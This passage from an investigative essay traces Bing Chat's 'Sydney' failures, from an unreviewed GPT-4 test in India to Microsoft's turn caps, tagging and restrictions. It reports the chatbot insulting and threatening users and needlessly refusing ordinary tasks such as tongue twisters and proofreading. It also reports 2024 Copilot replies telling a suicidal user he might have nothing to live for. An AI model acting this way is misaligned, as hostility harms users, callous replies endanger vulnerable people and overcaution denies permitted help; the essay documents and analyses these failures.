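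Nobody has published the warning itself. The sources were anonymous and spoke four months after the failure, for an article about friction between the two companies, when OpenAI's side had good reason to remember having been cautious. The reported wording is also vague. "Bizarre" could describe a declaration of love or harmless nonsense, and OpenAI could have expected strange answers without having seen the chatbot threaten anyone. OpenAI may have based the warning on its own tests of the model or on news from India.

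Even so, the warning makes Scott's position harder to defend. If the report is right, people who knew the model expected it to misbehave in roughly this way before Microsoft showed it to the public, and they recommended more training as a remedy. A warning given early in 2023 would have come at most a few weeks before the launch, so acting on it would have meant postponing the launch while Google was preparing its own chatbot.

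### The Indian test and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Several former OpenAI insiders have said that an early version of GPT-4 reached Bing users in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, described the episode to Roose for a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Parts of his account are better supported than others. Microsoft has not disputed that it ran tests in India. The article said only that "some OpenAI employees believed" a 2022 test included GPT-4, and others had told Kokotajlo about the lack of approval. He also said that the safety board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that the board did nothing to stop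 Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

If that last claim is true, people in a position to object knew about the problem before February 2023. Kokotajlo's is the only published account that they knew. He gave no date for the reports and did not describe the strange behavior, which could have been hostility like that Gupta reported or something milder. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that this was the one specific complaint he made in the article, and suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why he and his fellow whistleblowers gave so little detail.

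The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026 in a profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the passage in *OpenAI #16*. According to the profile, Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, was leaving a meeting when an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released a model there before completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the matter "was kind of completely ignored". The passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, though Mowshowitz took it to mean GPT-4. Windows Central, citing an earlier report on Altman's dismissal, also reported that Altman was at the meeting and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

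The test came up in court a month later, in May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued the company and Altman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported her testimony that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it. She did not think the model itself presented a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety procedures that people could rely on.

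The jury also watched parts of a video deposition by McCauley that day. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". In the testimony it reported, she discussed Altman's candour in general; the New Yorker is the source that connects her with the Indian test. CryptoRank went further and listed the test among the red flags that led to the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023.

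Campbell's view of the risk deserves some weight because it did not help the side that called her to testify. Her view also fits Altman's stated hope of making mistakes "while the stakes are low". By her account, giving some Indian Bing users an early GPT-4 was a low-stakes mistake, and a company that follows its procedures only when the danger is obvious will have had little practice following them by then. The reports don't mention anyone asking her about the insults.

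A review might not have caught the chatbot's rude replies. The safety board looked for major risks, and rudeness would probably not have counted as one. Microsoft has said that a predecessor of the board reviewed and approved its early 2023 release. The chatbot in that release threatened von Hagen a week after it opened. Still, the skipped review might have meant that people at both companies knew a new model was running in India and were waiting to hear how it behaved. Gupta's complaint went to a support agent who was not waiting for such reports.

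### When Microsoft denied the test and when it confirmed it

Microsoft has described the Indian trials in several ways, and the versions do not fit together easily.

| When | Who spoke for Microsoft | What Microsoft had run in India | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Feb 2023 | Jordi Ribas | An early prototype of the new Bing, also tried in other small markets | Marcus |
| Late Feb 2023 | A spokesperson | A chat feature "based on earlier models", from late 2020 | Semafor |
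| June 2024 | Frank Shaw | Nothing that used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model | NZ Herald |
| After June 2024, exact date unknown | Not named | GPT-4, on Bing | Madhyamam |

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, made the denial in the June 2024 New York Times article, in reply to Kokotajlo. Shaw added that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

Microsoft's confirmation is much less well documented. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, reported that Microsoft reversed itself after the New Yorker's investigation appeared on 7 April 2026. The article summarizes other people's reporting and does not quote a statement or name a spokesperson. It is good enough evidence that Microsoft abandoned the denial, especially since Campbell described the test under oath a few weeks later, but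 poor evidence of when, which could have been any time after June 2024.

Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, but Ribas had mentioned India to the Associated Press the day after the launch, when explaining why the name Sydney kept turning up. He did not mention complaints. For more than a year afterwards, Microsoft's statements distanced the Indian chatbot from the one that had misbehaved in public, most strongly in its denial of June 2024.

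### Which model Gupta was using

None of these accounts connects Gupta's complaint to the unapproved test. Kokotajlo, Campbell and the New Yorker described a model that Microsoft released without review, while Gupta described a rude chatbot called "Sidney". Gupta may have been using the unreviewed model or one of the earlier models that Microsoft says it tried in India from 2020.

Microsoft's statement of late February 2023 seems to favour the earlier models, but it covers only when the trials started and what they started with. Microsoft could have put a new model behind the same chat window in the autumn of 2022 without making the statement false. It also had reason to be vague, since it made the statement about three weeks before it admitted that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4. After its interview with Ribas, the Associated Press believed that the new Bing was built on GPT-3.5, the model behind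 ChatGPT.

The timing favours GPT-4. Microsoft had been working with the new OpenAI model since late summer 2022, and Kokotajlo dated the Indian test to that year. Parakhin's tweet also supports this. If, as he claimed, Sydney had run for most of a year without complaints of hostility, then something had probably changed by the time complaints appeared on 23 November and 5 December, and a new model is the obvious candidate. But two dated posts are weak evidence of a change, and his claim about the quiet months comes from the same analysis that missed the complaints. One of Marcus's readers also found a 2021 forum post about a Bing chatbot named Sydney, so people were already writing about the older version.

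The similar style also suggests a shared model but doesn't prove it. Two different models could have produced similar characters if Microsoft gave them similar instructions or trained them on similar example conversations.

Gupta was more likely than not talking to an early GPT-4, but nobody has shown it. Microsoft could settle the question from its own records, and the answer would change how useful the complaint was as a warning. If the model was GPT-4, a user had seen the February failure in something close to the product Microsoft was about to launch. If it was an older model, the complaint was weaker evidence of how the new one would behave, but stronger evidence that the problem came from something Microsoft was adding to every model it used.

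### Who saw the failure, and who could have stopped it

Windows Central concluded that Microsoft either didn't know how its chatbot behaved or was negligent in releasing it. That choice is too simple, because a company of Microsoft's size could have information on its own website without anyone in authority over Bing knowing about it.

Users in India had seen the failure by 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch. Gupta reported it publicly the same day, in the place where Microsoft invites customers to report problems. The complaint doesn't meet the definition of detection used here, because the agent who read it could not change the chatbot and did not understand what the complaint was about. There is no sign that she passed it on to anyone who could make changes.

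Accounts differ on whether the news reached anyone who could have delayed the launch by another route. Parakhin could have delayed it or ordered more tests, and he maintained that the hostility surprised him. His later admission makes that more plausible, if anything, because an executive covering up a known problem would be unlikely to begin with a boast that a search of the company's own forum could disprove. According to Kokotajlo, it was the safety board that knew. Both men could be right if reports of strange behavior went to the board and never reached Parakhin's team, or if they were too vague for his team to recognize the behavior as "this type". McCauley and the other OpenAI directors could dismiss Altman but had no control over Bing, and the employee told McCauley about a skipped review, not that the chatbot was insulting people.

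Scott's statement is still partly defensible. A trial with real users is not a lab, and real users found the hostility in India. His remark may also hold for the conversation that prompted it, since none of the replies quoted from the forum resembles a declaration of love. But Gupta only annoyed the chatbot and then threatened to report it, which a paid tester could have done in an afternoon. And if finding the failure required real users, Microsoft already had some. A small release had exposed the failure eleven weeks early, much as the theory of iterative deployment predicts, and a support agent had asked whether the problem was about Bing.

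## Microsoft's account of what it changed and how fast

Microsoft described its response to the hostile conversations in blog posts, release notes and executives' tweets, most of them from February to June 2023. These are the best record of what the company changed, but Microsoft wrote them as product news for its testers. Its three posts from February don't mention any threats, insults or declarations of love.

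### The diagnosis after the first week

The first post, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, appeared on 15 February and covered seven days of testing in more than 169 countries. Most of it was good news. Microsoft reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up", and that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", a use the company had not fully foreseen. The first weaknesses it listed were in answers that needed live sports scores or figures from financial reports.

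The hostility came further down, in milder terms. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not "in line with our designed tone". Microsoft gave two causes:

- A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Microsoft thought it might need a tool for clearing the conversation and starting again.
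- The model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it, and it was looking at ways to give users finer control.

Both causes are plausible, given how the system worked. By turn 20 the model was continuing a long text and could easily respond to the wrong part of it. A program that continues text also tends to match the text's style. But neither cause explains hostility in fairly short conversations with patient users, such as the *Avatar* dispute.

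The post was tentative about remedies, but Microsoft had already begun to change the service. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) quoted a spokesperson who said the company had updated the service "several times in response to user feedback" but did not say what the updates were.

Microsoft's explanation became narrower after 15 February. Its posts of 17 and 21 February say that long sessions confuse the model, but leave out its copying of the user's tone. Microsoft didn't explain the omission. The reason may simply be that both posts were about a limit on conversation length, and shorter conversations address confusion more easily than copied tone.

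### The cap and its relaxation

Microsoft announced the cap on Friday 17 February in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, subtitled "Updates to Chat". The cap limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing told them to start a new topic, and they had to clear the conversation by clicking a broom icon.

Microsoft had said the trouble began at 15 questions, so a cap of five was well below that point. The only reason it gave for choosing five was convenience, since the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns. Microsoft may also have known that shorter conversations were going wrong, as several published ones had, but the post doesn't mention them.

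Many testers wanted longer chats back, and on 21 February, four days after setting the limits, Microsoft raised them to six turns per session and 60 chats per day. In *The new Bing and Edge*, posted that day, Microsoft said it had set the limits in response to "a handful of cases". It said long and intricate sessions like these were not something it "would typically find with internal testing", and that the purpose of the preview was to find them. The post did not mention the Indian forum thread, which Ben Schmidt had drawn attention to the day before.

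Altman was making a similar case for OpenAI. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported the change alongside his tweet that it was critical to show people such tools early, "while still somewhat broken", to get enough input to fix them.

Executives announced most later increases in tweets. *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, from the technology site Neowin, reported the first, from Mikhail Parakhin, on 24 February. Users noticed the rise to eight turns per session in early March before Parakhin confirmed it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*. A few days later the limit fell back to six by mistake. Parakhin apologized and said that the daily limit had gone up again, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*. Microsoft's release note, as quoted by Endicott in *Everything new for Bing*, recorded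 a single rise from six turns to ten, omitting the step to eight.

The executives gave few reasons for raising the limits. When Yusuf Mehdi announced ten turns per session on 8 March, he credited "steady progress with quality of experience", but Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) noted that he offered no specifics. He announced 15 turns on 13 March (Neowin, 2023). Michael Schechter, another Bing vice president, said of a weekend trial of 20 turns that Microsoft wanted "to see how things go" (Neowin, *Microsoft Bing Chat is testing 200 daily turns and 20 in-session turns*, 2023). Microsoft later made that limit permanent, and Jordi Ribas announced an increase to 30 turns on 1 June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

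| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Who announced or confirmed it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Feb | 5 | 50 | Bing team | Microsoft |
| 21 Feb | 6 | 60 | Bing team | Microsoft |
| 24 Feb | 6 | 100 | Mikhail Parakhin | Neowin |
| About 4 Mar | 8 | 100 | Mikhail Parakhin | Neowin |
| 7 Mar | 8 | 120 | Mikhail Parakhin | Neowin |
| 8 Mar | 10 | 120 | Yusuf Mehdi | Neowin |
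| 13 Mar | 15 | 150 | Yusuf Mehdi | Neowin |
| 25–26 Mar | 20 (trial, later permanent) | 200 | Michael Schechter | Neowin |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Jordi Ribas | Neowin |

Within four weeks of imposing the cap, Microsoft was again allowing sessions of the length at which it had said the trouble began. The cap was 20 messages per session in May, when Microsoft opened the preview to everyone. By June it would have allowed Roose's 27th message, the first to draw a hostile reply, but not his 44th, which drew the declaration of love. Microsoft evidently considered the longer sessions safe enough, but it never published the results behind that judgment.

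Microsoft later gave two accounts of what the cap was for. On 22 September 2023, Parakhin tweeted that "nobody hits 30, like, seriously", and called the limit mostly a way to slow down automated programs and a reminder to start a new conversation (reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). But in a paper for that November's AI Safety Summit in the UK, Microsoft (2023) still listed the cap among its measures for managing risk. It said the cap was meant to limit "conversational drift", its term for very long sessions in which the replies became repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft introduced the cap for one reason and kept it partly for another.

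A year after the launch, Microsoft still did not describe drift as solved. Its February 2024 description of the chatbot, by then called Copilot, repeated the April 2023 statement that Microsoft would "continue to evaluate additional approaches" to drift, and little else in that passage had changed (Microsoft, 2024). In its list of safeguards, the version of 10 November 2026 mentions neither drift nor a limit on turns. Copilot may instead remind people to take a break after a long conversation (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot now uses models from several developers, so the omission is weak evidence about whether Microsoft ever fixed the drift in the model it launched with.

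### Which other changes Microsoft documented

On 15 February, Microsoft said it was "considering" a setting for precision and creativity. Its release note of 3 March introduced three tones: Precise, for short answers that stay close to the search results; Creative, for longer and more descriptive answers; and Balanced, in between. A counter now also showed users how many turns they had left. The tones gave users more control over style, as Microsoft had promised in its first post. It is less clear that they would have kept the chatbot from copying an angry user, and Microsoft did not claim this in the note.

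In the same note, Microsoft said it had improved some behaviors that had constrained replies unnecessarily or "made them appear defensive or adversarial". This is the closest it came to officially stating that it had worked on the hostility itself. The two faults are nearly opposite, since a chatbot that refuses too much is controlled too tightly and one that attacks its users is controlled too loosely. Microsoft covered both in one sentence and did not say what it had changed or how it knew that the replies were better.

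Microsoft announced a more specific change only on Twitter, where Parakhin said in late February that it had fully introduced a tagging system that "allows the model to disambiguate between different parts of the context". The tags marked which parts of the text were hidden instructions, user messages, search results or the chatbot's own replies. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) explained that the old system had sometimes confused what the user had said with what the chatbot had said. If the chatbot mistook its own accusation for the user's, it could well respond as if somebody had insulted it. Tags might also have helped in cases like mirobin's, by separating a news article about the chatbot from the user's own words.

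This change comes closest to corrective action of any Microsoft disclosed, because it targeted the first cause in the company's diagnosis. Parakhin called it a prerequisite for raising the limit on turns, so it explains the later increases better than Mehdi's "quality of experience" does. It was also a prerequisite for "Prompt v96", a new system prompt that would change the chatbot's tone of voice and relax some constraints. The evidence did not support gHacks's claim that the major issues were now in check. Parakhin had promised significant improvements two days earlier but published no test of them, and tags would not obviously stop a model from copying a user's tone.

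Microsoft documented the fourfold increase in search data only as a plan. It wrote on 15 February that it was "planning" to give the model four times as much supporting text from the web for questions with factual answers, such as numbers in financial reports. Its April document did not give the amount. The plan was a response to wrong figures like those in the launch demonstration. It could have either reduced or increased the chatbot's hostility. Better evidence might have settled the *Avatar* dispute at once, but more text from the web could also have included more articles about the chatbot's bad behavior.

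### Changes to the hidden instructions

Microsoft acknowledged that it was revising the system prompt but did not publish the revisions. When users first leaked the rules in February, its communications director, Caitlin Roulston, called them "part of an evolving list of controls", as BGR reported. Parakhin's version number also suggests frequent changes, though nobody outside Microsoft knows how it counted versions.

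In its February posts, Microsoft did not mention two rules that people commonly credit it with adding after the hostile conversations. One required the chatbot to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user, and the other required it to refuse to discuss its own existence. The evidence for both comes from the chatbot's behavior and from the leaked instructions of another product.

On 22 February a Bloomberg reporter thanked Bing Chat for being cheerful, and it suggested that she ask, "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When she clicked the suggestion, it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. It also ended a chat when she asked whether she could call it Sydney. The report, The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023), said only that Microsoft "appeared" to have imposed new restrictions. A spokesperson told the reporter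 that the company would go on tuning its "techniques and limits", but neither confirmed nor denied the new restrictions. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* described the change more firmly as a ban on Bing talking about "itself".

The hidden instructions for GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, leaked in May 2023 and contain the wording of the two rules. The rules required the assistant to refuse to discuss "life, existence or sentience" and to stop replying when it disagreed with the user. The instructions also banned replies that were "accusing, rude, controversial or defensive". A programming assistant has little need for such rules, so they may well have come from Bing, where the need was obvious. That would fit what the Bloomberg reporter saw, but it is an inference from one product to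 another and doesn't show when Bing changed.

The chatbot's behavior also can't show which layer Microsoft had altered. A new line in the system prompt could have led the model to end the conversation, or a classifier might have detected the word "feelings" and substituted a stock reply. The suggested question is weak evidence for a classifier. A model instructed not to discuss its feelings should have been less likely to suggest a question about them, but a different part of the system may have written the suggestions.

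### The layers in the April document

Microsoft's fullest account of its safeguards is the responsible-AI document of April 2023, which describes them layer by layer. For most of the layers, the harm it names is something other than hostility:

- **System prompt and classifiers.** Microsoft presented these together, as protection against content such as self-harm, violence, hateful speech, inaccurate information and illegal activity.
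- **Search results.** These were meant to keep answers factual. Early evaluations suggested that unsupported statements were more common in calculations, financial information, and exact dates and prices.
- **Sign-in.** Users needed a Microsoft account for the full version, which discouraged abuse and let the company act against people who broke its code of conduct.
- **Notices.** The product told people that they were dealing with an AI system, and offered suggested questions such as why Bing would not respond on some topics.
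- **Limit on turns.** Microsoft introduced this against conversational drift, including replies that were inconsistent with the chatbot's "intended tone".

Only the last item deals directly with what had gone wrong in February. The document does not mention the tags that Parakhin had credited with such an improvement, or ending conversations over a disagreement. Microsoft may have left out engineering details, but a reader who had only this document would conclude that keeping conversations short was the company's only specific defence against a hostile Bing Chat.

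Microsoft also said it had expanded its "Report a Concern" page to cover content the chatbot generates, and that its operations teams reviewed the feedback users sent. Such a channel would at least have given a complaint like Deepa Gupta's a better chance of reaching someone who could act on it.

### What the usage figures can show

Microsoft never published how often Bing Chat's replies were hostile. It published approval ratings for the answers and the length of conversations, but the rate of hostile replies can't be worked out from either.

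The 71 percent approval figure is for "AI-powered answers". The post discusses chat separately, so the figure may not include conversations at all. It presumably counts only people who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Even if it did cover chat, Bing could have pleased most of its users while threatening a few of them. The 100 million daily active users that Endicott reported in March don't rule that out either, and that figure is for Bing as a whole.

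The figures for conversation length are more useful but hard to compare. Besides the 90 percent of conversations with fewer than 15 messages, Microsoft reported on 17 February that about 1 percent had 50 or more. It did not say whether its message count included the chatbot's replies. If it counted replies, 15 messages would be seven or eight turns, well short of the 15 questions at which Microsoft said the trouble began. Roose sent 61 messages, so his conversation was in the top 1 percent under either method of counting.

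The rarity of long conversations would make the failure rare only if short ones almost never turned hostile. The overall rate depends on how many conversations there were of each length and what proportion of each turned hostile. Microsoft gave rough figures for the number of conversations of each length, but didn't say what proportion turned hostile. If one in ten of the longest 1 percent did, that would be 10 hostile conversations in every 10,000. If one in a thousand of the shortest 90 percent also did, that would add another 9. Microsoft's figures are equally consistent with both of these rates and with far lower ones.

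Microsoft said in its April document that it updated its measurements whenever it changed the product or a safeguard, so it should have had figures from before and after at least some of its changes, though perhaps none for tone. It described the method in detail but published no results.

### Smith's "24 hours"

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the company's boldest claim about speed in early March, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. In the transcript, CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, he said that the chatbot had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of prompting of a kind Microsoft had not anticipated. "By the next evening", he said, this was no longer possible, and "we were able to fix the problem in 24 hours." According to the narration, part of the fix was to limit the number of questions and the length of conversations, so the cap of 17 February is the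 natural end point for measuring how long the fix took, but the result depends heavily on the starting point.

Smith's figure is right if counted from Roose's article, which the New York Times published on 16 February. The cap followed about one day later, which was quick for a company of that size. But Smith's own account starts with the conversation, which took place on the evening of 14 February, three days before the cap. The next evening, Microsoft published its first-week post, in which it imposed no limit and thanked testers for "a few 2 hour chat sessions". So before Roose's article appeared, the company already knew of sessions that long and had tied long sessions to replies in the wrong tone. Roose also wrote in the article that other early testers had argued with the chatbot or received threats from it.

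Microsoft limited the length of conversations ten days after the launch. That interval is the best measure of how long the preview's testers used the chatbot without a limit, and it doesn't depend on what anyone at Microsoft had read. Ten days is still fairly quick, but it is much longer than "24 hours", and the difference matters to the users who encountered the hostility in the meantime.

The longest interval, 86 days, starts with Gupta's forum complaint of 23 November 2022. It includes the time the company lost by not noticing the problem, which Smith's version leaves out. That time matters as much as the speed of the response when judging the claim that gradual release brings failures to light early. But the 86 days are not a fair measure of how quickly Microsoft's engineers responded, because there is no evidence that any of them had seen the complaint, and Gupta may have been using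 an older model.

The end point is also open to dispute. Parakhin announced the tags about eight days after Roose's article, and the note about "defensive or adversarial" replies came a week after that. If those changes were needed, Smith's engineers had not finished the job by 17 February. When the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, complained that the chatbot was no longer fun, Smith compared the company to a driver who slows down when the road gets difficult and speeds up once there are guardrails, which would make Microsoft's changes within 24 hours a slowdown rather than a finished fix.

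## Behaviour after the restrictions

After 17 February 2023, people who asked Bing Chat about itself mostly got the reply "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." The chatbot added that it was still learning and ended the session. Reporters and forum users described similar behaviour over the following week, though none of them asked it the same set of questions before and after the restrictions.

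### Refusals

Matt O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler, went back to it within days. In *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*, O'Brien (2023) wrote that it now politely declined technical questions about how it worked and what rules it followed, though it would have answered them a week earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* listed "Who is Sydney?" among the questions that got the stock reply, but also "What is Bing Chat?" and "How are you?"

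After the Bloomberg reporter lost her session by clicking on a question about the chatbot's feelings, she asked, "Did I say something wrong?" and got several blank responses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*. When she asked whether she could call it Sydney, it replied that it had nothing to tell her about Sydney and added, "This conversation is over. Goodbye." Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* quoted that exchange. The wording differs from the stock message, so the model may have composed it. The new restrictions had made the chatbot brief, but this reply was still fairly rude.

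The restrictions also affected people who had no interest in Sydney. On 22 February, DaleRoss (2023) complained on Microsoft's forum, in *Conversation Stoppers*, that asking "Can you explain the new Bing Chat feature?" had ended the session and used up a turn. DaleRoss already knew the answer and had wanted to make a video showing others how useful Bing Chat was.

Some abilities disappeared by accident. Parmar (2023), who edits the site Windows Latest, found that Bing Chat, which had written good questionnaires before the update, would no longer write them. Mikhail Parakhin told him that this seemed to be "a side effect of concise responses" and "definitely not on purpose", and that the team would add it as a test case. Microsoft had therefore also shortened the replies, which it had not mentioned in its posts about the cap. Shorter replies would have put less of the chatbot's own text into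 each conversation, which may have helped keep its behaviour stable, but they also made it worse at tasks that needed long answers.

### "Lobotomized"

Users made two kinds of complaint. One was that the restrictions had made the chatbot less useful. Tangermann, in *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI*, quoted Jacob Aron, an editor at New Scientist, who had just been given access and thought Microsoft had restricted the chatbot "to the point of being useless". A Reddit user got very short answers even after asking for complete ones, and a programmer found five turns too few to work through a coding problem.

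Other people missed the character. "Of course MS lobotomized her," one wrote on Reddit. Popular Science quoted Peter Yang, a product manager at the games company Roblox, who found it funny that people wanted connection from an AI built to give them answers. Some users kept looking for Sydney. Gizmodo reported that one asked for a sign that Sydney was still there, and Bing Chat treated the message as a writing request and offered an enthusiastic blog post on the subject.

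Complaints like these are evidence that the restrictions worked, at least for a while. People who wanted the old behavior and tried to get it were failing. They are not evidence that Microsoft had improved the chatbot's grasp of facts. Futurism asked it whether the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, a mistake for which Google's chatbot Bard had become notorious that month. Bing Chat said yes. (The Very Large Telescope in Chile took that picture in 2004.)

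Aron's main objection was that users could no longer correct a statement they knew to be false. Parmar also found that the chatbot tended to end the conversation when a user disagreed with it at length. Under these rules, the chatbot would probably have given the wrong year to the person who asked about *Avatar* in February, then politely ended the conversation instead of insulting them. That would have been better for the user, but it would not have corrected the error that started the quarrel.

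Microsoft was confident enough to widen the release five days after it imposed the cap. On 22 February, it brought Bing Chat to its smartphone apps and announced plans to add it to Skype.

### As the limit rose from 5 turns to 30

If the cap alone had been preventing the hostility, the threats should have returned as Microsoft raised the cap over the spring.

The few reports of hostility in ordinary use between March and September 2023 describe mild cases. The clearest is OnMSFT's *Bing Chat is still showing its ‘rude personality’ even with restrictions* (2023), published on 1 May and based on Reddit posts. One user asked for help with the controller for Stadia, Google's discontinued games service, and Bing Chat ended its instructions with "I hope this helps, suckers." A stock apology then replaced the message. Another user, who had chosen the Creative tone, described a problem, and Bing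 Chat replied "that sucks". When the user pressed further, it wrote, "What do you want me to say??" and ended the conversation.

OnMSFT did not say that it had reproduced either exchange, and a joke about "suckers" is much less serious than blackmail. But neither user seems to have been trying to provoke the chatbot. In the first exchange, the filter was also still removing text after the user had seen it, as it had in February.

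By August, nearly all the complaints were about excessive caution rather than hostility. Windows Latest (2023) reported a surge in conversations ended by the chatbot, and found that the remark "Bard is better than you" was enough to end one. Below the chatbot's farewell, Bing displayed suggested replies for the user, including an apology for having offended it. The chatbot also refused to write a tongue twister, saying it might harm someone. When a Reddit user who relied on it to proofread emails in a third language asked for help, it listed other tools instead. It did the proofreading after the user downvoted its replies and started again. Windows Latest called the reply listing other tools "almost dismissive", and the August reports describe little that was more hostile.

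The quiet months are weaker evidence that the problem was fixed if few people held long conversations. Parakhin was surely exaggerating when he wrote that nobody reached 30 turns, but if very long sessions were rare, raising the limit to 30 was a less severe test of the chatbot than it appears. The press had also lost interest, so a rude reply that would have made headlines in February might have drawn only a few comments on Reddit in July.

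Even with those reservations, the contrast is large. In February, a preview with about a million testers produced at least half a dozen famous cases in ten days. From May, anyone could use the product, some users were hoping to meet Sydney again, and several of the February failures had needed only a few turns, so hostility in ordinary use had almost certainly become much rarer. The reports can't show which change was responsible, because Microsoft kept the new instructions and filters and added tags that marked who had said what while it raised the limit. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* took the first substantial increase as a sign that the tags were working, but the increase showed only that Microsoft believed they were.

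### What "it came back" can mean

People have announced Sydney's return several times since, but they have meant different things by it. The claim can mean that the model Microsoft launched in February 2023 has turned hostile again, which would be good evidence that Microsoft had only contained the failure. It can also mean that the same product has turned hostile on a newer model, which would be evidence more about Microsoft's testing. Or it can mean that another company's model, unconnected to Bing, is writing in Sydney's character, which is almost no evidence about what Microsoft repaired.

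Some users could still elicit the Sydney persona on purpose during 2023, so the model was still capable of producing it. However, a persona that appears only when users try to elicit it does less harm than one that insults people who ask routine questions, such as when a film is showing.

The recurrence that drew most attention came in late February 2024, when the product was already called Copilot. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, described three exchanges that users had posted:

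- A user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot not to use emojis, because they would cause "extreme pain". It used one, apologised, and did it again three more times. Then it wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died.
- Copilot accused another user of lying and asked not to be contacted again.
- Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all". Copilot at first said he had a lot to live for, then reversed itself within the same reply, suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for, and finished with a devil emoji.

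Microsoft responded that it had investigated and that the behavior was limited to a few prompts that people had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". A spokesperson said nobody using the service as intended would see it. Fraser denied doing anything "particularly sneaky or tricky".

Microsoft's answer is plausible for the emoji request, which pairs a rule that is very easy to break with an absurdly high penalty and reads like a test of the chatbot. But the request isn't a prompt injection in the usual sense. The answer is much weaker for Fraser's question. He may well have been testing the chatbot too, but a person in real danger could type the same question, and a company that offers a chatbot to the general public has to expect it. Microsoft's remedy was to strengthen its filters and to "detect and block these types of prompts". This is containment, because it doesn't change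 how the model itself responds to such messages.

The replies resemble Sydney's. Copilot wrote "I don't care if" twice in a row to the first user and began consecutive sentences to Fraser with "Maybe". Evan Hubinger had pointed out the same repetition in Sydney a year earlier, and the chatbot in India also had a habit of ending replies with an emoji. It is less clear whether the same model wrote them. Neowin reported in March 2024 that Parakhin had just made GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, available to free Copilot users. Most free users in February were therefore presumably still on an older GPT-4, which could have been a direct descendant of the launch model or even the launch model itself. Davalos and Bass did not say which version the three users had. The safest description is that the same product misbehaved again in a similar style, probably on a related model.

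### The end of the old model

The same announcement is the best evidence that an older model stayed available. Parakhin said that subscribers to Copilot Pro, the paid version, could use a toggle to go back to the older GPT-4. According to a story circulating among Sydney's admirers, this option still ran the original model, and Microsoft retired Sydney when it removed the toggle in August 2024.

The removal is well attested. One admirer lamented it on Twitter on 6 August. The next day, a subscriber wrote on Microsoft's forum that the option had disappeared a few days earlier (ejihnen, 2024, *Toggles for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in Copilot Pro completely disappeared*). The subscriber had checked four versions of two browsers and the iPhone app, and could find no explanation from Microsoft. Two more subscribers confirmed the removal within a week. One said they had subscribed because of "the old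 creative model" and could no longer talk to it.

No comparable evidence supports the claim about what ran behind the toggle. The subscribers who complained on the forum didn't mention Sydney. Microsoft could have put a retrained version behind the menu label "Older GPT-4" at any point in the preceding year and a half. A loyal user who recognised the old style may have been right, but could equally have been talking to a related model with similar instructions.

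The toggle is also easily confused with the choice between Precise, Balanced and Creative, which Microsoft removed for some business customers at about the same time, in July 2024. In the forum thread *Conversation Styles Missing* (BrittneyRobertson, 2024), a user relayed an explanation from Microsoft's support staff that the company wanted to spare people the "cognitive overhead of model selection" and let Copilot choose. If Microsoft removed the toggle for a similar reason, it retired the old GPT-4 as part of simplifying a menu. Retiring a model ends its failures and may remove their cause, but there is no sign that anyone at Microsoft chose it as a remedy for this failure.

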